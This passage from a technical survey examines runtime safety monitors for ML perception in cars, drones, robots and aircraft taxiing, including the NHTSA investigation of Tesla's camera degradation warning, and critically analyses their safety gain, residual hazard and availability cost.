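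The monitor made two checks, and an alarm from either one stopped the car. The first measured the contrast of the image and raised an alarm if it was too low, as it might be in fog or with a blurred lens. The second compared the boxes in consecutive frames and raised an alarm if, for example, a box suddenly appeared in front of the car, since this could be a ghost detection (a box around something that isn't there).

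| What the researchers counted | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first count, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the wrong frames and needlessly rejected 6.5% of all frames. By the second count, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, which prevented half of these accidents but reduced availability by 80%. With 53 runs, that is roughly four of about eight accidents, so the estimate of half is very rough.

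Most of the difference in AC comes from the rule that one alarm ends the run. The car doesn't start again, so every remaining frame counts as lost. If alarms occurred independently, a monitor that raised an alarm in only 2.2% of frames would lose 80% of the driving time in a 220-frame run. Correct alarms also end the run, but the frame count includes them in SG and records no loss for them, even when the detector has only missed someone far from the car's path.

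The two counts also differ on safety because a frame counted as wrong if the detector missed any object or drew a box where there was none, and many of these errors could not have affected the outcome. Those that could were probably concentrated in the short time after the pedestrian stepped out. A monitor can do well on the rest of the run without helping during that time.

The accident count ignores braking distance. The simulated car stopped from one frame to the next, so some alarms that prevented an accident in the simulator would come too late on a road. The count also treats a stationary car as safe, although a sudden stop in traffic can cause a crash. The loss of availability would be much less than 80% if the car could drive on after a false alarm. The runs also contained far more damaged images than ordinary driving does, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of the loss on a clear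 day.

### Comparing one frame with the next

A frame-to-frame consistency check relies on people and cars not jumping about, appearing from nowhere or vanishing. It needs no access to the network, and an engineer can read and verify the rule. But in the CARLA scene, a real pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars also appears suddenly, and the check cannot distinguish this from a ghost. This was harmless in the experiment because the car braked in either case, but a system that deleted the boxes of suspected ghosts could delete the pedestrian.

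The check also misses errors that persist. If smoke hides the pedestrian in every frame, the detector reports an empty road each time, and the check finds no inconsistency between frames.

*TRIM* replaces the hand-written rule with a small network. The network takes summaries of a LiDAR detector's activations over four frames (1.5 seconds) and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. In the test, the detector missed at least one road user in about 15% of 6,019 frames of recorded driving.

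Using several frames helped only slightly. The main measure was the probability that the monitor ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one; guessing would score 0.5. It rose from 0.686 with one frame to 0.704 with four. To catch 80% of the frames with a miss, the four-frame monitor had to reject 50% of the good frames, compared with 54% for the single-frame version. At that setting, its SG was about 0.12, its RH 0.03 and its AC 0.43. To catch 95%, it had to reject 76% of the good frames. These results date from October 2026, so the crudeness of the CARLA monitor is only part of the problem.

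### Which missed objects are dangerous

TRIM's labels don't distinguish between misses in the corridor. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the dangerous ones during operation. Their network, SPARQ, takes the scene as the car perceives it, the car's planned path, and the estimated position and velocity of an object that the detector may have missed. It classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ looks for a better one among alternatives, and it can assess about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds.

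To train it, Chakraborty and colleagues removed a road user from recorded Las Vegas traffic and had a planner choose a path through the altered scene. They then put the road user back and scored the path on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, in that order of priority.

SPARQ and a worst-case method both identified 92% of the safety-critical plans. The worst-case method calculates everywhere the missed vehicle could go and rejects any plan that enters that area. But 65% of the worst-case method's safety-critical alarms were false, compared with 28% of SPARQ's. In two example scenes, the worst-case method accepted only a complete stop, while SPARQ found a lane change in one and a short detour off the road in the other.

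This preserves much more availability while catching the same share of dangerous plans. However, SPARQ depends on another monitor to detect that an object is missing and roughly locate it, and TRIM's results suggest that detection is the harder part. The test also measured agreement with the scoring rules on recorded scenes, and no car drove the repaired plans.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) comes closer to counting accidents. It describes a last-resort emergency brake and tests it in simulation, using only collisions that braking could still have prevented. Of 140,292 such conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the brake missed 75, or about 0.05%. All 75 were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which the measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact. In another set of runs, the brake activated in 799 of 71,497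 cases where no braking was necessary, or 1.1%.

Those numbers are far better than those from CARLA, but the tasks are different. The simulation of vehicles ahead assumed that the system was tracking them stably, so it mainly tested the decision to brake. The system would fail if the detector missed the vehicle entirely. The false-braking rate is also per simulated encounter, so how often a driver would experience false braking depends on how many such encounters occur in an hour of driving.

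### Choosing a landing place for a failing drone

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) analyses the hazards of a seven-kilogram drone that delivers defibrillators in a city. If the drone can no longer fly safely, its last resort is to stop the motors and open a parachute. The parachute makes it much less likely to kill someone it lands on, but landing on a busy road can still cause a crash that kills several people. If the drone can still steer, it should therefore look for a safer place to land before stopping the motors.

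A year later, the same team built and tested an emergency landing system, described in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022). It works from a single photograph taken at a height of about 50 metres. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, building, tree, low vegetation, person, car or background. Software then searches for zones with no road, building or car within a safety radius of two metres, which it enlarges by 70% to allow for errors in the drone's height and camera angle. It ranks these zones by what they contain and by their distance from danger. Low vegetation ranks above trees because the camera cannot see what is under a tree. A zone can still qualify if it contains people, since the drone would come down by parachute.

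Processing the full-resolution photograph would take about a minute, so the system shrinks it first and may lose small details. The monitor therefore runs the same network at full resolution on a small patch around the best zone. If the sharper image shows a road, building or car, the monitor rejects the zone and checks the next one. If it rejects every zone, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

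Guerin and colleagues scored this monitor on 420 images, made up of 70 test photographs and five altered versions of each. They did not calculate AC, because the only purpose of an emergency landing is to protect people.

| What the researchers counted | SG | RH |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The two rows use different scales. The first row gives shares of the unsafe zones, of which the monitor rejected 80.5% and accepted the rest. The second row gives the average safety score of the final landing place, where a place containing a road, building or car scores zero. On that scale, the monitor removed 0.108 of a total hazard of 0.320, or about a third.

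### How rejecting a safe zone can endanger people

The first count ignores the safe zones that the monitor wrongly rejects. Such a mistake would usually just delay a car, but it can be dangerous for the drone, because there may be no other good place to land. Suppose the network ranks a lawn first and a strip of road, misclassified as grass, second. Without the monitor, the drone would land on the lawn. If the monitor wrongly rejects the lawn and then accepts the road, the drone lands in traffic. If it rejects both, the drone parachutes down from wherever it is, which may also be above a road.

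The results for each kind of image show how much this matters. The last two columns give the average reduction in a hazard score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the landing place contains a road, building or car.

| Images | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Reduction from choosing a zone instead of parachuting on the spot | Further reduction from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.502 | 0.144 |
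| Brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.396 | 0.144 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.327 | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.321 | 0.026 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.500 | 0.134 |
| Pixel trap (a sensor defect) | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.519 | 0.087 |

On images with motion blur, the monitor caught 94% of the unsafe zones, its highest share in any condition, but it also rejected half of the safe zones and improved the landing by only 0.026, its smallest improvement. In fog, it caught far fewer unsafe zones but improved the landing nearly four times as much. The share of errors caught therefore does not show in which conditions the monitor helps most.

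The table also shows how poor the fallback of parachuting on the spot is. On unaltered images, even the unmonitored system chose a place that scored 0.502 better on average. A monitor that rejected every zone would lose that whole improvement, yet it would have a perfect RH of zero in the simplest form of the measures.

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet tried two additions that made the monitor stricter. One rejected a zone if the network gave a substantial score to a dangerous category, even when a safe category scored higher. On unaltered images, this raised the share of unsafe zones caught from 82% to 90%, but the share of safe zones rejected rose from 10.5% to 18.7%, and the improvement the monitor provided fell from 0.144 to 0.122. This addition helped only on the images with altered brightness.

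The other addition was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off to measure how much its answers vary. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one part. Here the network processed each patch ten times. For every pixel and category, the monitor took the average score plus three standard deviations, so that a dangerous category with an uncertain score would count for more.

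The team's 2021 paper presented Monte Carlo dropout as a promising monitor on the basis of example images. In the 2022 test, it made almost no difference. On unaltered images, the improvement rose from 0.144 to 0.148, while computing time rose from about 2 seconds to 35. With shifted pixels, the result got slightly worse. The network had only two dropout layers, which may explain why its answers varied so little, so the test doesn't show that the method fails in general. But a half-minute delay is dangerous for a drone that may be losing power.

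### A landing system that remembers hazards

de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, took a different approach, which uses many frames and no separate monitor. Their system converts each segmented image into a map of risk, with grass at 0 and people and vehicles at 4. It combines the maps during the descent by keeping the highest risk it has ever recorded at each point. If the network detects a car in one frame and misses it in the next, the place stays marked as dangerous. A road also stays marked after the car has driven away, which is sensible because another may follow.

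The drone heads for a point that combines low risk with a short distance, and descends only while that choice remains stable. Because the system ranks places by risk instead of accepting or rejecting them, it always has a destination. However, because it remembers earlier detections, a single false one can mark a good landing place as dangerous for the rest of the descent.

De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues tested the system on recorded video of four urban scenes, with 100 trials for each scene and configuration. It chose a landing spot with no high-risk object within half a metre in 90% to 100% of trials, compared with 45% to 86% for spots chosen at random. The main weakness is that the researchers used the same kind of segmentation, applied to a view from 30 metres, to decide whether an object was there, so a trial would count as a success if the network failed to recognize a person both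 during the descent and from 30 metres. They also did not test the system without its memory, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the memory.

### Explaining errors by the operating conditions

None of these systems explains why perception fails. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that describes the conditions in which a detector makes errors, and scored it by SG, RH and AC. They used 6,127 driving photographs for training and 2,626 for validation, all from the public BDD100K collection. The detector was a large version of YOLOv5. For each image, the monitor received the weather, road type, time of day, measurements of brightness, contrast and clearness, and whether the image was blurry or low in contrast. It learned which combinations of these conditions were associated with missed objects.

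The monitor groups similar conditions into what Salvi and colleagues call dataclouds. Each has a typical example, its prototype *p*, and a spread *σ*. The degree to which new conditions *o* belong to the cloud is:

*μ*(*o*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖² / *σ*²)

This value equals 1 at the prototype and one half at a distance of *σ*, and it approaches zero as the distance grows. The method is called fuzzy because conditions can belong partly to several clouds. Each cloud has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to be reliable" (or unreliable). As training images arrive one at a time, the monitor either adjusts an existing cloud or starts a new one.

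Training produced ten clouds, eight of them reliable. One unreliable cloud represented very dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other represented images of city streets on overcast days, with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues turned the rules into a written ODD that excludes both. Unlike a list of activations, this specification is something an engineer can read, question and change.

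They then evaluated the monitor inside this ODD, which contained 87% of the validation images. They count any missed object as an ordinary misperception, and call it hazardous if the object is in a region directly ahead of the car, such as a stopped car in the same lane. This definition is cautious because a single missed frame is normally harmless. In their scenario, the tracking software loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more.

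For hazardous misperceptions, the results were as follows. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Hazardous errors caught | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 40% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 23% | 40% |
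| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0% | 3% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can reduce hazard without harming availability, but their figures support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor has a low AC because it rarely intervenes. They attribute its low SG to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions and left little to gain. But an RH of 0.005 means that hazardous errors remained, and the monitor caught none of them.

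There were only about eleven such errors. A monitor that rejected 3% of the images at random would also have caught none of them about 70% of the time, so the test is too small to show whether the fuzzy monitor is better than chance. For ordinary misperceptions, the fuzzy monitor's SG was 0.018, its RH 0.397 and its AC 0.014. It caught about 4% of the errors while rejecting 2.5% of the correct outputs, which is slightly better than chance. SG and RH should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but here the totals differ, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

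Even inside the recommended ODD, the detector missed at least one object in roughly 40% of the images, so weather and brightness apparently explain only a small part of its errors. The rules seem more useful for deciding where a detector should operate than for catching its mistakes there.

### How many false alarms an intervention can afford

The most systematic recent test of what alarms achieve is *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), which studied monitors that predict when a robot arm will fail at a task such as picking up an object. The researchers ran the robots in a simulator and saved its complete state every few steps. From each saved state, they could replay the attempt several times, either letting the robot carry on or making it perform a scripted recovery. They calculated separately what would be lost by stopping and starting again. Comparing these outcomes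 shows whether an intervention would have helped, which ordinary records cannot show because they contain only what actually happened.

For stopping and starting again, they derived the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using. In simplified form:

break-even rate = (failures per success) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. In one setting, there were 0.16 failures for every success. A simple monitor that watched for lack of progress saved about 0.08 per failure by ending the attempt early, while each false alarm added about 1.24 because the robot had to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that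 recognized every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% in the two main settings.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then judged several monitors by five standard measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 comparisons on these measures, but in none of the 15 that tested whether acting on their alarms clearly reduced costs compared with never intervening. One monitor did reduce costs in some further tests with weakened robots that failed much more often.

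These percentages do not carry over to cars or drones. Every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time, so a missed failure wasted a few seconds and hurt nobody. If a missed failure could kill someone, catching it would be worth far more, and many more false alarms would be acceptable. The results also depend on the recovery action. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed attempts included a point from which the robot was likely to succeed by carrying on, but 33 included a point from which it was likely to succeed with the scripted recovery. With the same monitor and the same alarms, using that script instead of a full reset cut the overhead by a factor of between 3 and 13.

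## Tesla's camera degradation warning and the crashes under investigation

Millions of Teslas can run Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision and perceives the road through cameras alone. These cars already have a monitor that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls the degradation detection system. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the cameras unreliable and warn the driver, but it leaves recovery to the driver. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which the system may have warned the driver too late or not at all.

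### Why Tesla added the system

Teslas used to carry radar as well as cameras, but Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla developed the degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. NHTSA does not give Tesla's reason, but the timing suggests that Tesla needed the system because it was removing the radar. When the sun dazzles the camera, radar can still measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, but a car without it has to detect that its only view of the road has become worse.

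The recovery action NHTSA describes is an alert to the driver. FSD may do more in some conditions. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla in which conditions FSD keeps driving, in which it hands control to the driver, and whether the car slows down before the handover.

An alert barely reduces availability. In the CARLA experiment, one false alarm ended the drive, whereas a false warning only makes the driver glance at the screen. Designers can therefore make a warning far more sensitive than an automatic stop, as long as drivers don't see so many warnings that they ignore them. But an alert removes a hazard only if the driver notices it, understands it and acts in time.

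In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road, or at a phone, could easily miss a silent message on a screen. But drivers learn to ignore a chime that often sounds for no good reason. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

### Nine crashes and what NHTSA has found

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

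NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and covers about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering 3,203,754 cars. By then the count had reached nine crashes. Reuters describes this stage as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

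In 2024, the alleged defect was that FSD's "engineering controls" failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the investigation had turned to the degradation detection system itself, which allegedly failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

NHTSA is concerned that Tesla's system can fail to recognize when common conditions have impaired the cameras, and that it can give a warning only immediately before a crash. NHTSA does not say how many of the crashes involved each problem. Missed degradation calls for a better detector or a lower threshold, while a late warning may come from a detector that works but takes too long to confirm the degradation. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions with a missed or late warning, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

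NHTSA based these findings about what the system did on incident data. It has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect, and its public documents do not show that a better warning would have prevented any particular crash. A driver might have ignored an earlier alert.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, and even if it had, the other six would remain. According to NHTSA's companion notice of the same title, which opened the engineering analysis, the incident data raise concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

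NHTSA selected these nine cases because they ended in a crash, so they exclude occasions on which a warning worked. Three out of nine therefore does not measure the share of hazard that the update removes. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also do not give a crash rate, because that total includes every Tesla in the US that has ever had FSD active. A rate would require the distance those cars drove with FSD in poor visibility.

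The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind the engineering analysis. Reports of seven of the nine crashes came from the media or from filings that manufacturers must make under a standing order, and reports of the other two came from Tesla.

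The number of people hurt in the nine crashes is unclear. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injury, along with one death. Reuters reported two injury crashes, and Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported one injury. The figures would agree if NHTSA had counted the fatal crash as an injury incident, but it did not do so in its 2024 table.

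### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, it asks for the data needed to calculate safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. For two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA requests the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and cases where the monitor correctly raised no alarm, along with the thresholds used. It also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust.

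NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real hazards the system detects.

On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is some evidence that Tesla could accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but the evidence is weak because a more sensitive system might brake more often, or harder, than those cars did.

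The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including those about the individual crashes, photon counting, driver alerts and false alarms. The public may learn little from the answers. When Tesla supplied data on eight crash reports in March 2026, it argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) that releasing the data would reveal how its software works and cause the company substantial competitive harm. An earlier reply in the same investigation has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

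The Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026) still treated the investigation as open on 5 December 2026 in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首*, but an AI wrote the article by summarizing public information.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 29 m/s (about 104 km/h or 65 mph) towards a stationary vehicle. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert, and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The stopping distance *d* depends on the speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the deceleration *a*:

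*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 29 × 1.5 + 29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 43.5 + 60.1 ≈ 104 m

At 29 m/s, the car covers 104 metres in about 3.6 seconds. If the alert leaves less time than that, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, though it can make it less severe.

| Alert before impact, if the car kept its speed | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 116 m | Stops 12 m short |
| 3 seconds | 87 m | Hits at 15 m/s (55 km/h) |
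| 2 seconds | 58 m | Hits at 25 m/s (91 km/h) |
| 1.5 seconds | 43.5 m | Hits at 29 m/s (104 km/h) |

An alert two seconds before impact would count as a detection in an ordinary test of the monitor, but the car would slow by less than 4 m/s before the crash. Each further second of reaction time adds 29 metres to the stopping distance. A driver who takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking would need 147 metres to stop.

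The car also covers some of the distance before the monitor alerts the driver. If dust starts to hide a stopped car 200 metres ahead, the monitor has about 3.3 seconds to recognize the problem and alert a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, but only 1.8 seconds if the driver takes three seconds to react. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert any disengagement occurs.

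NHTSA has not published the speeds in the nine crashes or the seconds between alert and impact, and has asked Tesla for both, so the calculation does not show that the warnings came too late for braking. A driver may also be able to steer around an obstacle, and has more time to react if the vehicle ahead is moving. If that vehicle keeps moving at 20 m/s, a gap of about 19 metres is enough under the same assumptions.

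Slowing the car automatically as soon as its view deteriorates would ease the time pressure on the driver. If visibility drops to 60 metres, a driver who first sees an obstacle at that distance cannot stop in time from 29 m/s, but can from about 20 m/s. Slowing to that speed automatically gives the driver a chance even before they react to any warning. However, it delays the trip unnecessarily whenever the monitor is wrong, and it may surprise traffic behind. Stopping completely in a live lane creates a new hazard.

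### When the monitor and the driver share the camera's problem

A monitor that uses the same cameras can still be useful, because simple image checks can often detect strong glare or heavy fog. The OOD monitor detected fog in the runway experiment.

A loss of visibility that leaves most of the image intact is harder to detect. Thin dust can hide a distant stopped car while nearby lane markings remain sharp. The detector then reports an open road, and the monitor has little evidence of an error because the image may look almost the same as one of an empty road. Analyzing the image cannot recover information that never reached the lens, so a camera monitor can at best detect that visibility is too short, without determining whether anything is hidden.

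If the detector and the monitor were trained on the same images, and few of those images show dust, both may perform poorly in dust, which would be a common-cause failure. Suppose the detector misses one vehicle in 1,000, and the monitor overlooks one in ten of the detector's errors. If the errors were independent, both would miss one vehicle in 10,000. But if the detector's misses all happen in thin dust, where the monitor overlooks eight in ten, both would miss eight vehicles in 10,000. A test on mostly clear images would not reveal this higher rate.

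NHTSA has not established that this happened in the nine crashes. The agency says FSD relies exclusively on cameras, and asks how the system identifies an obscured view and which conditions it cannot recognize. Judging by their names, the two failsafes also seem to work from camera images, but Tesla's description of them is not public.

The driver is only partly independent of the cameras, because low sun or fog that blinds a camera can also make it hard for a person to see. A driver who looks up at an alert may then be unable to find the obstacle. But drivers have a different viewpoint, and they can lower a sun visor or slow down. They are most useful as a fallback if the warning comes before the car enters the worst of the glare or fog.

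### Whether the driver is ready

The landing system in the runway experiment had a written ODD and a monitor to enforce it. With FSD, the driver has to do some of that work by deciding whether the conditions are suitable. NHTSA wrote in its first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that this was their responsibility. In July 2026, it added that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

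Tesla says that FSD requires a fully attentive driver, but some of its public statements give a different impression. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions, in reply to a post with a video claiming that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each of 15 such examples is accurate. Krisher (2024), in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, reported that the agency had already written to Tesla in May 2024 about the conflict between its public statements and its owner's manuals.

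Other evidence concerns drivers' attention in general, not specifically in poor visibility. In September 2026, a member of Congress cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. The videos suggest that drivers are not always available as a fallback, but not how often this happens. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that any visibility problem contributed.

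If the driver's account is true, an alert on the screen could not have helped, however early it came. Digital Trends describes a more common problem called automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds may therefore be too short an estimate for a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour.

### The dispute over cameras alone

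Tesla's case against radar is partly that it can conflict with the cameras. The radar may return an echo from something ahead while the camera shows a clear lane. The echo could come from a stopped car that the camera has missed, or from a metal sign above the road. A system that follows the radar may brake for signs, while one that follows the camera gains nothing from the radar. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk considers this ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, published messages in which Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar.

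The argument is plausible for a radar with poor resolution, but Musk gave no measurements in the quoted messages. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Lambert replied that it did, and argues that it is now widely available.

Tesla also points to better image processing. In April 2025, it said it had developed "direct photon counting", which it claims eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software reads the camera chip's light measurements more directly, before ordinary processing turns them into a picture. This could help when the chip records differences in brightness that the finished picture loses, but it could not restore light blocked by fog or dust. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the related update or which cars had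 it, and in July it asked for test results.

Tesla also points to FSD's overall safety record. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers asked NHTSA whether it had independently checked the company's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. Even if those claims are right, an average over all journeys would not show how well the system handles glare or dust.

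A second type of sensor, such as radar, can provide an independent check on a camera. Sunlight does not dazzle radar, and radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. Radar has its own faults, but they are less likely to occur at the same time as the camera's. LiDAR can also provide an independent check, although it uses light, as a camera does.

Evidence from inside Tesla is suggestive but incomplete. According to Electrek, engineers reportedly warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. Tesla also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limitations of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes, and has demanded the tests and correspondence behind it. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla had found radar to be safer. The document's contents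 are not public, however, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla found.

A designer can use radar without merging its data into the main perception model. A separate monitor can compare the radar data with the model's output, as in the winter-coat case, and treat a disagreement as a reason to warn the driver or slow down. Musk regards such disagreement as confusion, but the monitor would use it as a signal. The monitor would still raise false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its validation work in reduced visibility from before and after the company dropped radar in 2021, and that work might help to show how many false alarms to expect.

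## Aircraft taxiing by camera with run-time assurance

In an experimental aircraft taxiing system, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the painted centreline that pilots normally follow between the gate and the runway. The system steers by this estimate and uses separate sensors to check it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, added monitors that slow or stop the aircraft if it strays from the line. According to Collins Aerospace, they built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

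### The run-time assurance pattern

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that requires them to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, because a part that no test reaches may contain a function nobody asked for. They learn little about a neural network this way, because almost any image exercises nearly all of the code, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement such as staying near the centreline.

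Run-time assurance limits the harm the network can do without verifying the network itself. The network steers as long as a monitor detects that the aircraft is within safe limits. If the aircraft crosses a limit, or is about to, a switch transfers control to a simpler function, which here slows or stops the aircraft. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the simpler function by conventional methods. This design, which pairs a capable but unverified component with a simple verified one, is called a simplex architecture.

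The pattern helps only if the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer asks whether engineers can always achieve that. Taxiing is a favourable case. The safety requirement concerns the aircraft's position, which instruments other than a camera can measure, so the monitor doesn't have to interpret the scene. The monitor can also be less accurate than the network. If the aircraft may stray up to 8 metres from the centreline and the monitor's estimate is accurate to within 3 metres, the monitor can confirm that the aircraft is safe whenever it measures 5 metres or less, although an error of 3 metres would be far too large for steering.

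### Four monitors and three commands

Three of the four monitors estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. The fourth examines the network's input.

| Monitor | What it observes | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Velocity from satellite navigation, added up over time to give a position | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | The painted line, located by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
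| Inertial | Acceleration, added up twice to give a position | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

The inertial monitor is the last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With *b* = 0.01 m/s², the position error is half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The system therefore starts the inertial estimate from the best position that GPS or computer vision last provided.

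A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. This preserves availability, since the aircraft can keep taxiing when GPS drops out. But it offers little protection against an estimate that is confident and wrong, because the system doesn't vote among the estimates.

A second component, the contingency manager, turns the chosen estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It bases the command on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres from the centreline and pointing 5 degrees away from it. At 30 knots (15.4 m/s), braking at 2 m/s² takes about 60 metres, during which the aircraft drifts another 5.2 metres sideways. It would stop 9.2 metres from the line, beyond the 8-metre limit. At 10 knots, it would need less than 7 metres to brake and would stop 4.6 metres from the line.

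The slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The simulated car in the pedestrian experiment had no such intermediate step, so each false alarm ended its run.

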